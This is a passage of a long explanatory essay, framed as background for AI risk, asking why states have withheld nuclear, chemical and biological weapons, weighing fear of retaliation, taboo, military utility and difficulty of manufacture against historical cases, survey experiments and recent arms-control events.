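# Do nuclear, biological and chemical weapons show that catastrophic harm can be limited, and would the same limits hold for AI?

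## What is the argument from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons?

Governments usually group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together as weapons of mass destruction. Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and kill through blast, heat and radiation. Biological weapons spread organisms that cause disease, or toxins that such organisms produce. Chemical weapons are poisons, such as mustard agent, which blisters the skin and damages the lungs, and sarin, which attacks the nervous system and stops breathing. All three are mass-casualty weapons, a broader term for any means of killing thousands of people or more in one attack.

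No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. States have very rarely used biological weapons. Chemical weapons have killed people in several wars since 1918, but never on the scale of the First World War. One reading of this record is that even governments at war can keep the worst kinds of harm within limits. If that is right, the same might hold for artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to cause deaths on a similar scale. That depends largely on why governments held back, and there are several competing explanations.

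### The weapons and the treaties

The weapons differ enormously in how many people they can kill. Fetter (1991), in *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, estimated the deaths from a single missile with a payload of about one tonne fired at a large, thinly populated city.

| Payload of one missile | Deaths without civil defence | Deaths with civil defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne of high explosive | 5 | 2 |
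| 300 kg of sarin | 200–3,000 | 20–300 |
| 30 kg of anthrax spores | 20,000–80,000 | 2,000–8,000 |
| 20-kiloton nuclear warhead | 40,000 | 20,000 |

Fetter took the figure for explosives from the German V-2 missiles that landed on London in the Second World War, which killed about five people each. He based the nuclear figure on the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The sarin and anthrax figures come from a model of how a cloud of fine particles drifts and thins out. Their ranges are wide largely because the weather affects how quickly the cloud disperses.

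On these numbers, anthrax is about as deadly as a small nuclear bomb, at least against unprotected people. Sarin is far less deadly, and kills thousands only in an unprepared city and in weather that suits the attacker. Political scientist Richard Price, quoted in The Week's *Why are chemical weapons worse than conventional weapons?*, similarly argues that chemical weapons in general never lived up to their reputation for mass destruction. Many nuclear warheads in service today are also several times as powerful as the small one Fetter considers. Even a well-kept rule against gas therefore prevents far fewer possible deaths than a rule against nuclear weapons would.

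Four treaties set the main rules. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, though not their possession. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and holding biological weapons, but has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing and holding chemical weapons, and international inspectors check that members comply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, commits them to negotiate towards disarmament, and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. It does not ban the five from using their weapons. A 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons outright, but none of the nine states that have them has joined it.

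### The argument in steps

No single author seems to state the whole argument. This version combines points that lawyers, arms-control analysts and journalists make separately.

1. Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are indiscriminate: their users cannot confine the effects to military targets.
2. Using them endangers the attacker's own leaders and civilians, because the effects may spread back or the enemy may retaliate.
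3. Leaders avoid weapons that endanger themselves and their own people.
4. Leaders do use controllable weapons, meaning weapons whose user can choose who is hit and can stop the effects from spreading.
5. So leaders hold back from the very weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and harm on a catastrophic scale can be limited.

The idea of an indiscriminate weapon has its background in the law of war. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, describes the principle of distinction as forbidding combatants to target civilians or carry out attacks that are indiscriminate in nature. Price says people regard gas as worse than bullets and bombs mainly because it is indiscriminate.

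The closest source on the fear of consequences is the work of two arms-control analysts, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) argues that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, and that international disapproval does not. This is deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that would outweigh its gains. Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), cites James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. A violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and restraint by one side alone was rare.

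Two sources describe the appeal of controllable weapons. The Persuasion essay *Dr. Strangelove's New Passion* contrasts the fascination in 1964 with deterrents that could kill on a massive scale and today's preference for munitions that can kill one passenger in a car and spare the driver. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in *Reason*, likewise says commanders want to manage very carefully how much violence they inflict.

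Leaders who avoid one class of weapon while freely using another are clearly not just peaceful people, so something about the weapons must explain the difference. According to the argument, it is how well leaders can control them. But a weapon that hits what its user aims at is also more useful for most military tasks, so a leader who cared only about usefulness would often make the same choice.

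In Lamberth and Scharre's own theory, a weapon's usefulness matters most. They hold that states weigh its military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects and the danger of destabilising the political order. Their main example is that most of the world has renounced chemical weapons, while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They attribute this to the unique political value of nuclear weapons. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars on whom they draw, also treat effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states manage to control a weapon. If so, states most readily restrain the weapons they find least useful, which is not very reassuring about the most destructive ones.

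### Harm at the target and harm to the user

The weakest step in the argument as it stands is from "indiscriminate" to "dangerous for the user". An uncontrollable weapon has effects that may spread back to the side that used it, but many weapons could harm civilians at the target indiscriminately without that risk.

An anthrax attack can be indiscriminate but controllable. Fetter estimates that the cloud from an anthrax warhead would be lethal for 10 to 30 kilometres downwind, while the Scud-B missile has a range of about 300 kilometres. An attacker could therefore kill tens of thousands of civilians from that distance with almost no risk from the spores. The victims would not carry the disease back to the attacker either, because anthrax does not normally pass from person to person. Fetter concludes that an army could use anthrax as discriminately as a chemical agent. Plague, by contrast,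 is highly contagious, and infected travellers could take it across a front line or a border. An attack can also be uncontrollable without being indiscriminate, as when soldiers release gas over a battlefield empty of civilians and the wind turns.

The risk of retaliation depends on the enemy's arsenal, its allies and its willingness to respond, and has little to do with how a weapon's effects spread. An enemy with missiles can answer a precise strike on a ministry as well as it can answer a gas attack. The term "leader exposure" means how far using a weapon would harm the leaders who order it, through spread or through retaliation. An epidemic that might come back gives the attacker a reason to spare a weak neighbour as well as a strong one, whereas fear of retaliation protects only those who can hit back or have an ally willing to do it for them.

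Leaders and civilians also face different risks. A ruler in a deep bunker might survive a war that killed much of the population, and not every ruler would count those deaths as a decisive loss. The argument is most plausible for leaders who are in danger themselves, or who answer to people who are. It is much weaker for attackers who act without a government, such as a terrorist organisation with no cities to lose.

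### What "limited" could mean

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because states can limit a weapon's use, its possession, or the total number of war deaths, and can succeed at one without succeeding at the others. Scharre and Lamberth sort agreements by the stage at which they intervene: some block access to the underlying technology, some ban production and stockpiles, some cap numbers, and some regulate use in war. The Geneva Protocol regulates use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly blocks access to the technology, and it leaves existing arsenals in place.

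The composite argument conflicts less than it appears to with Lamberth and Scharre's theory, because it is about which weapons leaders will use, while their contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons is mostly about which weapons states will give up. A government can keep its nuclear weapons without using them, as the nuclear powers have done for decades.

Neither kind of limit caps the number of deaths. In 2013, the White House said that a chemical attack on Ghouta, in the suburbs of Damascus, had killed 1,429 people. By then the Syrian war had killed more than 100,000, according to The Week, and nearly all of them would have died even if everyone had obeyed the ban on gas. Someone who argues that the world can limit catastrophic harm must therefore mean only that it can keep any single attack or exchange of attacks from killing on an extreme scale.

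For that narrower claim, how much failure is tolerable depends on the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre count the Chemical Weapons Convention among the most effective agreements even though some states have violated it. That is reasonable, because a ban on gas that is only partly obeyed still saves lives, whereas a single all-out nuclear war would defeat the whole purpose of banning it.

### Four explanations of restraint

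Leader exposure is one explanation of why governments have held back. Competing explanations include a taboo against the weapons, their low military value, and the difficulty of making them. Each explanation would support a different conclusion about future dangers.

A taboo is a shared belief that using a weapon is wrong in itself, whatever the advantage. Jonathan Tucker, a historian of chemical weapons quoted in The Week's *Chemical warfare*, traces the taboo on gas to an innate human aversion to poison, and adds that established nations regard poison as a cowardly way for the weak to defeat the strong. Others trace it to the threat that gas poses to civilians. If they are right, a weapon's indiscriminate effects can produce restraint through moral revulsion alone, even when the user is in no danger. Dominic Tierney argues in *The Atlantic* that the United States cultivates the taboo partly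 out of self-interest, because its lead in conventional arms is so large that weapons of mass destruction are among the few things that could cancel it. A taboo with that origin might still bind people who sincerely believe in it, but its strongest supporters would have less reason to defend it if their interests changed.

A weapon's military utility is how well it does a task compared with the other weapons available. The historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in his blog series *Collections*, argues that modern armies gave up gas because it does not work well enough for them. By his estimate, a mask and protective suit cost about $500 to $600 per soldier, while no armour that a person can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. Armies that rely on moving fast also do not want to contaminate ground they are about to cross. Devereaux concludes that armies would quickly return to gas if a new agent could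 defeat the protective equipment. If he is right, the abandonment of gas is not evidence that leaders would renounce a weapon that worked.

The last and simplest explanation is that governments and other attackers may have refrained because they could not make the weapons. This fits nuclear weapons best. Fetter describes their development as expensive, easy to detect and relatively easy to obstruct with export controls. It fits chemical weapons much less well. He puts the production cost of nerve agents as low as $10 to $20 per kilogram in 1991 prices, so the sarin for one missile would cost a few thousand dollars. Producing enough is still an obstacle, because a battlefield attack takes tons of agent and most nerve agents do not store well, as Devereaux points out. But difficulty of manufacture cannot explain why a state with a full stockpile leaves it unused, and it offers no protection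 once production becomes easy.

These explanations are hard to tell apart when two well-armed states face each other, because both sides may fear retaliation, find the weapon repugnant, and doubt that it would help them. Cases where the enemy cannot retaliate are a better test. Devereaux explains what low utility predicts in those cases. The other predictions in the table follow from each explanation's mechanism, taken alone.

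| Explanation | Prediction about attacks on an enemy who cannot retaliate |
|---|---|
| Leader exposure | Use becomes more likely, unless the effects could spread back to the attacker |
| Taboo | Leaders still hold back, even where the weapon would help them |
| Low military utility | Strong armies hold back because they have better weapons; weak armies may use it on unprotected people |
| Difficulty of manufacture | The enemy's weakness makes no difference; only attackers who can obtain the weapon use it |

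In practice, the causes act together. Fetter attributes the absence of gas from the battlefields of the Second World War both to doubts about its usefulness and to fear of the other side's stocks. The Hoover Institution similarly attributes the bans on chemical and biological weapons to both revulsion at indiscriminate killing and doubts about their military value. If a powerful state did not use such a weapon against a defenceless enemy, the taboo and low military value would explain its restraint equally well. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the state's commanders believed the weapon could do for them.

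## Do leaders withhold nuclear weapons because they would be hit themselves?

Fear of retaliation is probably at least part of the reason leaders withhold nuclear weapons against enemies who also have them. A leader who attacks such an enemy must expect nuclear explosions at home. But nuclear-armed states have also fought wars against enemies who had no nuclear weapons, and did not use theirs even when they lost. Fear of retaliation explains those cases much less well, and most of the academic dispute is about what else held leaders back.

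### How retaliation reaches the leaders

Radioactive fallout lands mostly downwind of the target, so the main danger to a nuclear attacker is retaliation. To retaliate after a surprise attack, the defender needs weapons that survive it, which strategists call survivable forces. Submarines at sea are hard to find, and missiles on trucks or in hardened silos are hard to destroy all at once. Someone with authority must also be alive to order the retaliation, and the order must get through. The remaining weapons must be able to destroy things the attacker values.

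A defender has assured retaliation if its forces can survive a first strike and hit back, and this deters an attack if the enemy knows it. If the defender's forces could not survive, the enemy could strike first and escape most of the punishment. The defender, knowing this, would have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

In *Nuclear Employment PD*, Odom and Welch (1980) sent a draft directive covering these requirements to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, for whom they worked. The draft required retaliatory strikes that would work even if the Soviet Union attacked without warning and tried to destroy as many American weapons as possible. It set aside a reserve of the most survivable weapons for later in the war and called for communications that could endure an attack. It also required at least two exercises a year involving the president and the secretary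 of defence, or those acting for them.

Carter signed the final version, *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980), on 25 July 1980. Its aim for American forces was that an adversary considering aggression should see no plausible outcome as a victory, however the adversary defined victory.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the estimates of deaths in a nuclear war that Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, gave Congress. A one-megaton warhead on a major American city would kill about a quarter of a million people immediately. A Soviet attack limited to American missile silos would kill between 2 and 22 million within thirty days, depending on the weather and the height of the explosions. For a massive exchange against military and economic targets, the highest estimates were 155 to 164 million dead in the United States and 64 to 100 million in the Soviet Union. Neither government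 could have protected its population from losses on that scale by winning the war.

### Aiming at the leadership

Threatening a population does not necessarily threaten its rulers, and Directive 59 tried to address this. Earlier American guidance, issued in 1974, had already listed political and military leadership among the targets, according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Carter's advisers mainly objected that existing plans offered little except enormous attacks. Brzezinski argued that an all-out war became more likely if it was the only kind the United States could fight.

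Under the directive, a first response would mainly target nuclear forces, command posts, armies and the industry that supplied them, which it called "military and control targets". The directive also required prepared attacks on the Soviet "political control system". A president could order these attacks immediately or withhold them for a long time.

Brown told Congress that Soviet leaders cared about the survival of their regime and its instruments of power at least as much as they cared about any losses among the general population, short of those in a general nuclear war. If so, a threat to cities might not be enough to deter them, so official US policy was to threaten the leaders and their regime too.

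At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Cyrus Vance, then secretary of state, disagreed with Brown. They argued that the threat to the Soviet population was what really deterred Moscow. If that is right, a threat to their people can deter leaders even when the leaders themselves are safe.

Later evidence weakens the case for the extra threat. The targeting review behind the directive had concluded that the Soviet Union believed it could win a nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, studies made after the Cold War suggest instead that Soviet military leaders thought neither side could win and had little confidence that their country would survive. Leaders who thought this hardly needed a threat to their command posts to deter them.

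Targeting leaders also created dangers. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, asked who would be left to stop the war if American weapons destroyed the Soviet command. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, feared that the policy would make Soviet leaders feel more vulnerable and the balance less stable. Leaders who expect to die in the first minutes of a war may decide to launch on warning, meaning before the incoming missiles land, so a false alarm could start the war. The American directive included prepared options for such a launch, although Brzezinski's staff objected that they were very dangerous.

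Brown accepted part of Stone's point. He told Congress that destroying the Soviet command could sometimes be against American interests, because somebody had to be able to end the fighting. So the threat deters best when leaders believe they are vulnerable but do not believe an attack on them is imminent.

### Could leaders see what was coming?

Deterrence by retaliation only works on leaders who can foresee the retaliation. In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), the Harvard Nuclear Study Group compared nuclear weapons to a crystal ball. The emperors and ministers who went to war in 1914 expected a short conflict. They would probably have decided against war if they had foreseen 1918, with millions dead and the German, Austrian and Russian monarchies gone. Leaders can foresee the effects of a nuclear war, because anyone who has seen photographs of Hiroshima knows roughly what a larger bomb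 would do to Moscow or Washington.

This argument is convincing for an all-out war but less so for a war that begins with a few weapons. Odom, who did much of the drafting of Directive 59, thought leaders would not escalate quickly, because they would realise how vulnerable they were and how few weapons they could spare. He imagined each side spending days or weeks searching for worthwhile targets. Brown, another senior official with access to the same intelligence, doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited. A leader who shared Odom's expectation might find a small first use less frightening.

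Knowing how a war would end helps leaders only if they still have a choice. In 1914, mobilisation plans were so rigid that governments found it hard to stop once they had started, and in 1979 Brzezinski's aides complained that American nuclear plans had the same fault.

Leaders can also misread their situation badly. *Escalation and Intrawar Deterrence During Limited Wars in the Middle East* (Terrill, 2009) describes two examples. When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973 to take back territory, they knew they could not destroy the country. They seem to have assumed that Israel's leaders knew this too, but the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, feared for the state's existence. In 1991 Saddam Hussein feared American nuclear weapons, yet expected his army to fight the American-led coalition to a standstill, partly because few people around him dared to correct him. Terrill suggests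 that Saddam might have acted more recklessly if he had understood how weak his conventional forces were. If so, his ignorance helped to keep the war limited, but such ignorance is not a reliable safeguard.

### Bunkers and the butcher's knife

Bunkers could leave leaders less exposed than the casualty estimates suggest. Governments have tried to protect their leaders. On 30 June 1980, less than four weeks before he signed Directive 59, Carter signed a directive entitled "Continuity of Government", according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. His administration also planned a fleet of six E-4B aircraft, some of which would serve as a flying command post for the president and senior commanders.

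This protection helps deter an attack, because an enemy might hope to avoid retaliation if it could kill everyone authorized to order it. But the same bunker would also shelter a leader who started the war.

How much bunkers matter depends on what the leader wants to keep. A bunker may save a ruler from the blast and the first weeks of fallout, but it cannot save the capital, the economy, or the officials and police through whom the ruler governs. Brown thought Soviet leaders prized these instruments of power. Bunkers therefore reduce the exposure of a leader who wants to go on ruling a functioning state only a little, and much less than they reduce the exposure of one who cares only about staying alive or expects to be overthrown anyway. Leaders of the latter kind are a particular worry near the end of a losing war.

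The Harvard law professor Roger Fisher had a different concern, that presidents would decide at too great a distance from the killing. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* traces his proposal to "Preventing Nuclear War", a 1981 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An officer normally accompanies the president with the launch codes in a case. Fisher suggested putting the codes inside a young volunteer's chest instead (Boing Boing, 2015). The volunteer would carry a heavy butcher's knife, and a president who wanted to launch would first have to kill him by hand.

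Fisher put the idea to friends in the Pentagon. They replied that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and added, "He might never push the button" (reproduced in siawyoung's blog post *roger fisher on proxy murder*).

Fisher's proposal would leave the enemy's missiles unchanged, so a president who thought only about retaliation would weigh the same risks with or without the volunteer. If the knife would change the decision, as Fisher's friends feared, then leaders' reluctance to kill also restrains them, and normal procedures make that reluctance easier to overcome. But the friends' concern was reasonable, because the president would need the knife to retaliate as well as to attack, and an enemy who doubted that the president could kill the volunteer would have less to fear.

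### Wars in which the enemy could not reply

The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. If leaders held back only because they would be hit themselves, this was when the United States would have been most likely to use the bomb again. Relations with Moscow were hostile, and from June 1948 Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin for almost a year. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain and supplied the city by air, but he did not attack.

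There are practical reasons for this. The American stockpile was small, and the Soviet Union might have retaliated heavily without nuclear weapons by sending its army into western Europe. Truman also seems to have found the bomb morally repugnant, although he had already used it twice. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded him saying in July 1948 that it was not a military weapon, because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people.

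Korea is harder for the exposure theory to explain. Chinese troops drove American forces back in the winter of 1950, and neither China nor North Korea had nuclear weapons. Truman told reporters that November that using the bomb had always been under active consideration, which so alarmed the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he flew to Washington. In the spring of 1951 Truman transferred nine bombs to military custody. By then the Soviet Union had a few nuclear weapons, but little ability to reach American cities with them. Commanders also wanted to save the limited stockpile for a possible war in Europe, and doubted that Korea offered suitable targets. In 1953 President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that a taboo surrounded atomic weapons and that the administration would have to destroy it. His complaint suggests that the taboo was influencing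 decisions.

By the Vietnam War the stockpile was no longer small, and the United States accepted defeat without using it. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but it had the support of the Soviet Union and China, which had them too from 1964. In 1967 scientists advising the Pentagon found that nuclear weapons would give American forces no decisive advantage, because troops and supplies moving through forest were poor targets. If an ally gave North Vietnam nuclear weapons, large American bases would be very good targets. When Richard Nixon brought up using nuclear weapons in April 1972, his adviser Henry Kissinger replied that it would be too much.

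Other nuclear-armed states have also fought wars without using nuclear weapons. China fought Vietnam in 1979, the Soviet Union fought for nine years in Afghanistan, and Britain fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982. For Britain and China, the stakes were fairly low and conventional forces were adequate, so those two wars are only a weak test of the theory.

Israel in 1973 came closer to a real test. Terrill reports that most scholars think it probably had a usable nuclear weapon by then. After the early Arab victories, some Israeli leaders believed the state was in danger and appear to have seriously considered using the weapon. Terrill attributes Israel's restraint to open discussion among its leaders, which let the more reasonable voices prevail, and then to the battlefield victory of 14 October, which removed the need. Neither Egypt nor Syria could have replied with nuclear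 weapons, though Egypt may have had biological ones and the Soviet Union supported both countries.

Some fear of retaliation is usually present in these cases, because even weak enemies often have powerful allies. But in Korea and Vietnam that fear was too slight to fully explain why leaders withheld nuclear weapons. The weapons' low military utility explains much of the rest, and there are also signs of moral reluctance.

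### Taboo or tradition?

*The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, is the best-known account of that reluctance. It compares American decisions about Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War, and argues that material explanations cannot account for why the United States used nuclear weapons against Japan but not in the later wars. Leaders came to see nuclear weapons as illegitimate during the first decades of the Cold War, under pressure from the anti-nuclear movement and from governments without nuclear weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments also developed a habit of restraint with each other.

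In later work she defined the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She described it as a bright line, and said that whoever crosses it enters a new world with consequences nobody can foresee. Her taboo therefore includes fear of what might follow as well as the belief that nuclear use is wrong whatever the advantage. This means that when a leader mentions danger, the statement could be evidence for her theory or for simple deterrence. Only statements like Truman's, about whom the bomb kills, are clear evidence of the moral belief.

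T. V. Paul, another political scientist, thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he points out that people do not normally plan to break a real taboo, whereas nuclear states train and equip forces to use their weapons. He attributes non-use to a tradition that states keep partly to protect their reputations. A state that broke it would look reckless, alienate its allies and encourage others to acquire nuclear weapons. Each year without use makes the tradition more valuable to states that benefit from it.

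A leader who feels a taboo would refuse to use nuclear weapons even if nobody else objected. A leader who is protecting a reputation, as in Paul's account, would ask how other governments might react, and might use the weapons if those governments seemed likely to forgive it. Attlee's flight to Washington fits Paul's account well, since Truman had to consider what his allies would accept. Dulles's complaint fits it too, because he treated the taboo as an obstacle in other people's minds.

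Threats are a problem for both. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, wrote about a series of crises in which American presidents used the bomb to intimidate. His introduction to *Protest and Survive* (Ellsberg, 1981) gives a then-recent example, the official claim that "the risk of World War III" would keep Soviet forces out of northern Iran. Governments that considered nuclear use unthinkable would struggle to make such threats believable.

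Joshua Schwartz argues in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth* (2024) that leaders have seriously considered nuclear use too often for a taboo to exist. But leaders can consider using nuclear weapons, find the idea repugnant and refuse, so his argument only rules out a taboo so strong that nobody even considers breaking it. John Baylis, James Wirtz and Colin Gray make a better objection in a strategy textbook. They point out that no nuclear state has yet let an invader destroy it rather than use its weapons, so the taboo has never been tested in a truly hard case.

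### What the survey experiments found

Since about 2010, researchers have looked for the taboo in public opinion. They randomly assign citizens to groups, describe an imaginary crisis with one detail changed between groups, and compare the answers. If people regard nuclear use as wrong whatever the advantage, making the weapon more effective should not increase support much.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino did this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) with several hundred American adults. Participants read a mock news story about a laboratory in Syria where the terrorist group al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles. In the main experiment, both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians, but the stated chance that conventional missiles would succeed varied between groups of participants.

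Sagan and Valentino posed a much starker moral choice in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Several hundred Americans read that Iran had attacked a US warship and that the war that followed had reached a stalemate. They could choose a ground invasion that would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, or a nuclear strike on the Iranian city of Mashhad to force a surrender. The number of Iranian civilians the strike would kill varied between versions of the story.

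| Scenario | Detail that varied | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in Syria | Both weapons have a 90% chance of success | 19% |
| Laboratory in Syria | Nuclear 90%, conventional 70% | 39% |
| Laboratory in Syria | Nuclear 90%, conventional 45% | 51% |
| War with Iran | Strike kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| War with Iran | Strike kills 2 million civilians | 48% |

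The Syrian results look much more like a judgment about usefulness than a taboo. Support for the nuclear strike more than doubled as the conventional alternative got worse. But four in five people preferred the conventional weapon when the two were equally effective, so they did have some objection to using a nuclear weapon. They may have objected on moral grounds or worried about setting a precedent.

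In the Iran scenario, which gave bleaker results, raising the deaths from 100,000 to 2 million reduced support for the nuclear strike by only eight percentage points. Another group considered conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion, compared with 56 per cent for the nuclear strike. The difference suggests a modest special aversion to nuclear weapons. Most people still preferred bombing when American soldiers' lives were at stake, despite the taboo and the rule against killing civilians.

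Later studies complicate this but don't overturn it. In experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino found that majorities endorsed nuclear use when it was the most effective option, though support fell when many civilians would die. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery, in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), returned to the Iranian scenario and found that Americans were more sensitive to the laws of war when the questions reminded them of those laws. Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells, in *Still Taboo?* (2021), found that vivid information about what a nuclear attack does to people reduced support for one, as Fisher would have expected.

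These studies cannot show what a president would do. Respondents decide in a few minutes, suffer nothing if they are wrong, and accept the stated odds because the researchers supplied them. A real president would question the odds, hear from allies and generals, and wonder what Russia or China might do next. The scenarios also leave out most of the retaliation that would put leaders themselves at risk.

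The surveys are better evidence about whether voters would punish a president for violating a nuclear taboo, and they suggest that many would not. So if American leaders have felt a taboo, it came mostly from their own beliefs or from the people around them. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) provides some evidence for this. Pauly studied the records of Cold War war games in which officials and military officers played out crises, and the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against enemies who had none. War games are also artificial, but these participants resembled the people who would advise a president.

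### Ukraine and the end of treaty limits

Russia's war in Ukraine again challenges these explanations. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and has no nuclear ally bound by treaty to defend it. When Vladimir Putin invaded in February 2022, he warned outsiders against interfering and put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. That September, with his army retreating in the north-east, he said that he would use all available means to defend Russian territory and that he was not bluffing. He then annexed four Ukrainian regions. In November his army withdrew from the city of Kherson, in one of those regions, but he did not use a nuclear weapon.

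Several things could explain why Russia did not use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. American officials warned of "catastrophic consequences" but were publicly vague about the details. A response could have destroyed Russian forces in Ukraine without touching Moscow, so the immediate threat was more to Putin's army than to Putin himself, although any fight between Russia and the United States might have escalated. Xi Jinping publicly opposed nuclear use or threats in Europe, and Russia depended heavily on Chinese trade. Paul's account emphasises risks of this kind. Putin said in October 2022 that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. He had reasons to say this whether or not he believed it, but the Ukrainian army was a poor target because it was dispersed and close to Russian troops.

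The Ukraine case supports three explanations for restraint, namely deterrence by countries other than the victim, concern for reputation, and the weapons' low military usefulness, but it does little to show how much each mattered. It gives only weak support to a moral taboo, since a leader who felt one would probably not have made nuclear threats. The threats also helped Putin, because fear of escalation made Western governments slower to send Ukraine some of their more powerful weapons.

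New START, the last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, ended on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, but later offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer. He wants a new treaty that includes China, but China refuses to take part.

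Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, defended letting the treaty go by saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate when China was building up without limits and Russia had many shorter-range weapons outside the treaty (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). Russian officials answer that Britain and France should then be included too. Each side wants to include countries that the other cannot easily bring in.

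By September the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In October he called the absence of a treaty extremely dangerous, according to a Vietnamese newspaper report (An ninh Thủ đô, 2026, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*).

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* points out, and two years later the United States and Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a category of missiles. The leaders in Shenzhen promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'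 from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin said the declaration contained no ambitious goals.

The wider Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. Its members normally review it every five years, but they failed to agree on a final document at their 2015 and 2022 conferences. They had scheduled the next for New York in April and May 2026, less than three months after New START expired. States without nuclear weapons have long complained that the five recognised nuclear powers neglect their promise to negotiate towards disarmament. That complaint is stronger now that New START's limits on American and Russian weapons, the last that were binding, have ended.

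None of this removes the danger to leaders who might start a nuclear war. Russia and the United States can each still destroy the other after absorbing an attack, with or without a treaty. But they have lost a source of reliable information about each other's forces. Leaders who know less about what the other side is building are more likely to fear a disarming first strike, and that fear could push a leader whose forces are vulnerable to fire first.

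## Why was poison gas withheld in some wars and used in others?

Since 1918, armies have mostly used poison gas against people who had neither gas masks nor gas of their own, and have mostly avoided using it against enemies who had both. Either fear of retaliation or a judgment that gas achieves little against a well-equipped army would explain this pattern, and it is often impossible to tell which did. The danger that gas would drift back onto its user seems to have mattered much less, even though that danger is what makes gas uncontrollable.

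### The First World War

The first large gas attack came on 22 April 1915 at Ypres in Belgium. German troops waited for a favourable wind and opened cylinders containing 150 tons of chlorine, which drifted into the French trenches, according to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall (and Rise) of Chemical Weapons* (2018). In 1899 the European powers had agreed at The Hague not to use projectiles to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany replied that it had fired no projectiles and had only opened cylinders. Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, calls this hair-splitting and collects other justifications from the time. Erich von Falkenhayn, who led the German general staff, said that ordinary weapons often failed completely against trenches. Others called gas humane because it wounded far more people than it killed.

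The British replied on 25 September 1915 at Loos, in northern France, with about 140 tonnes of chlorine. The wind was light and uneven, and in places the gas drifted back into the British trenches. It injured more than 2,000 British soldiers and killed fewer than ten. One gas officer reportedly refused to open his cylinders because the wind was wrong, but his divisional commander, who was not in the trench, ordered him to go ahead.

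The British kept using gas after Loos, and both sides controlled it better by putting it in artillery shells that burst on the enemy's side of the line. The armies fired about 66 million gas shells during the war, by the Carnegie Council's count. In 1915 the danger of shifting winds mainly changed how armies delivered gas, though Mattox lists it among the reasons great powers later found gas more trouble than it was worth.

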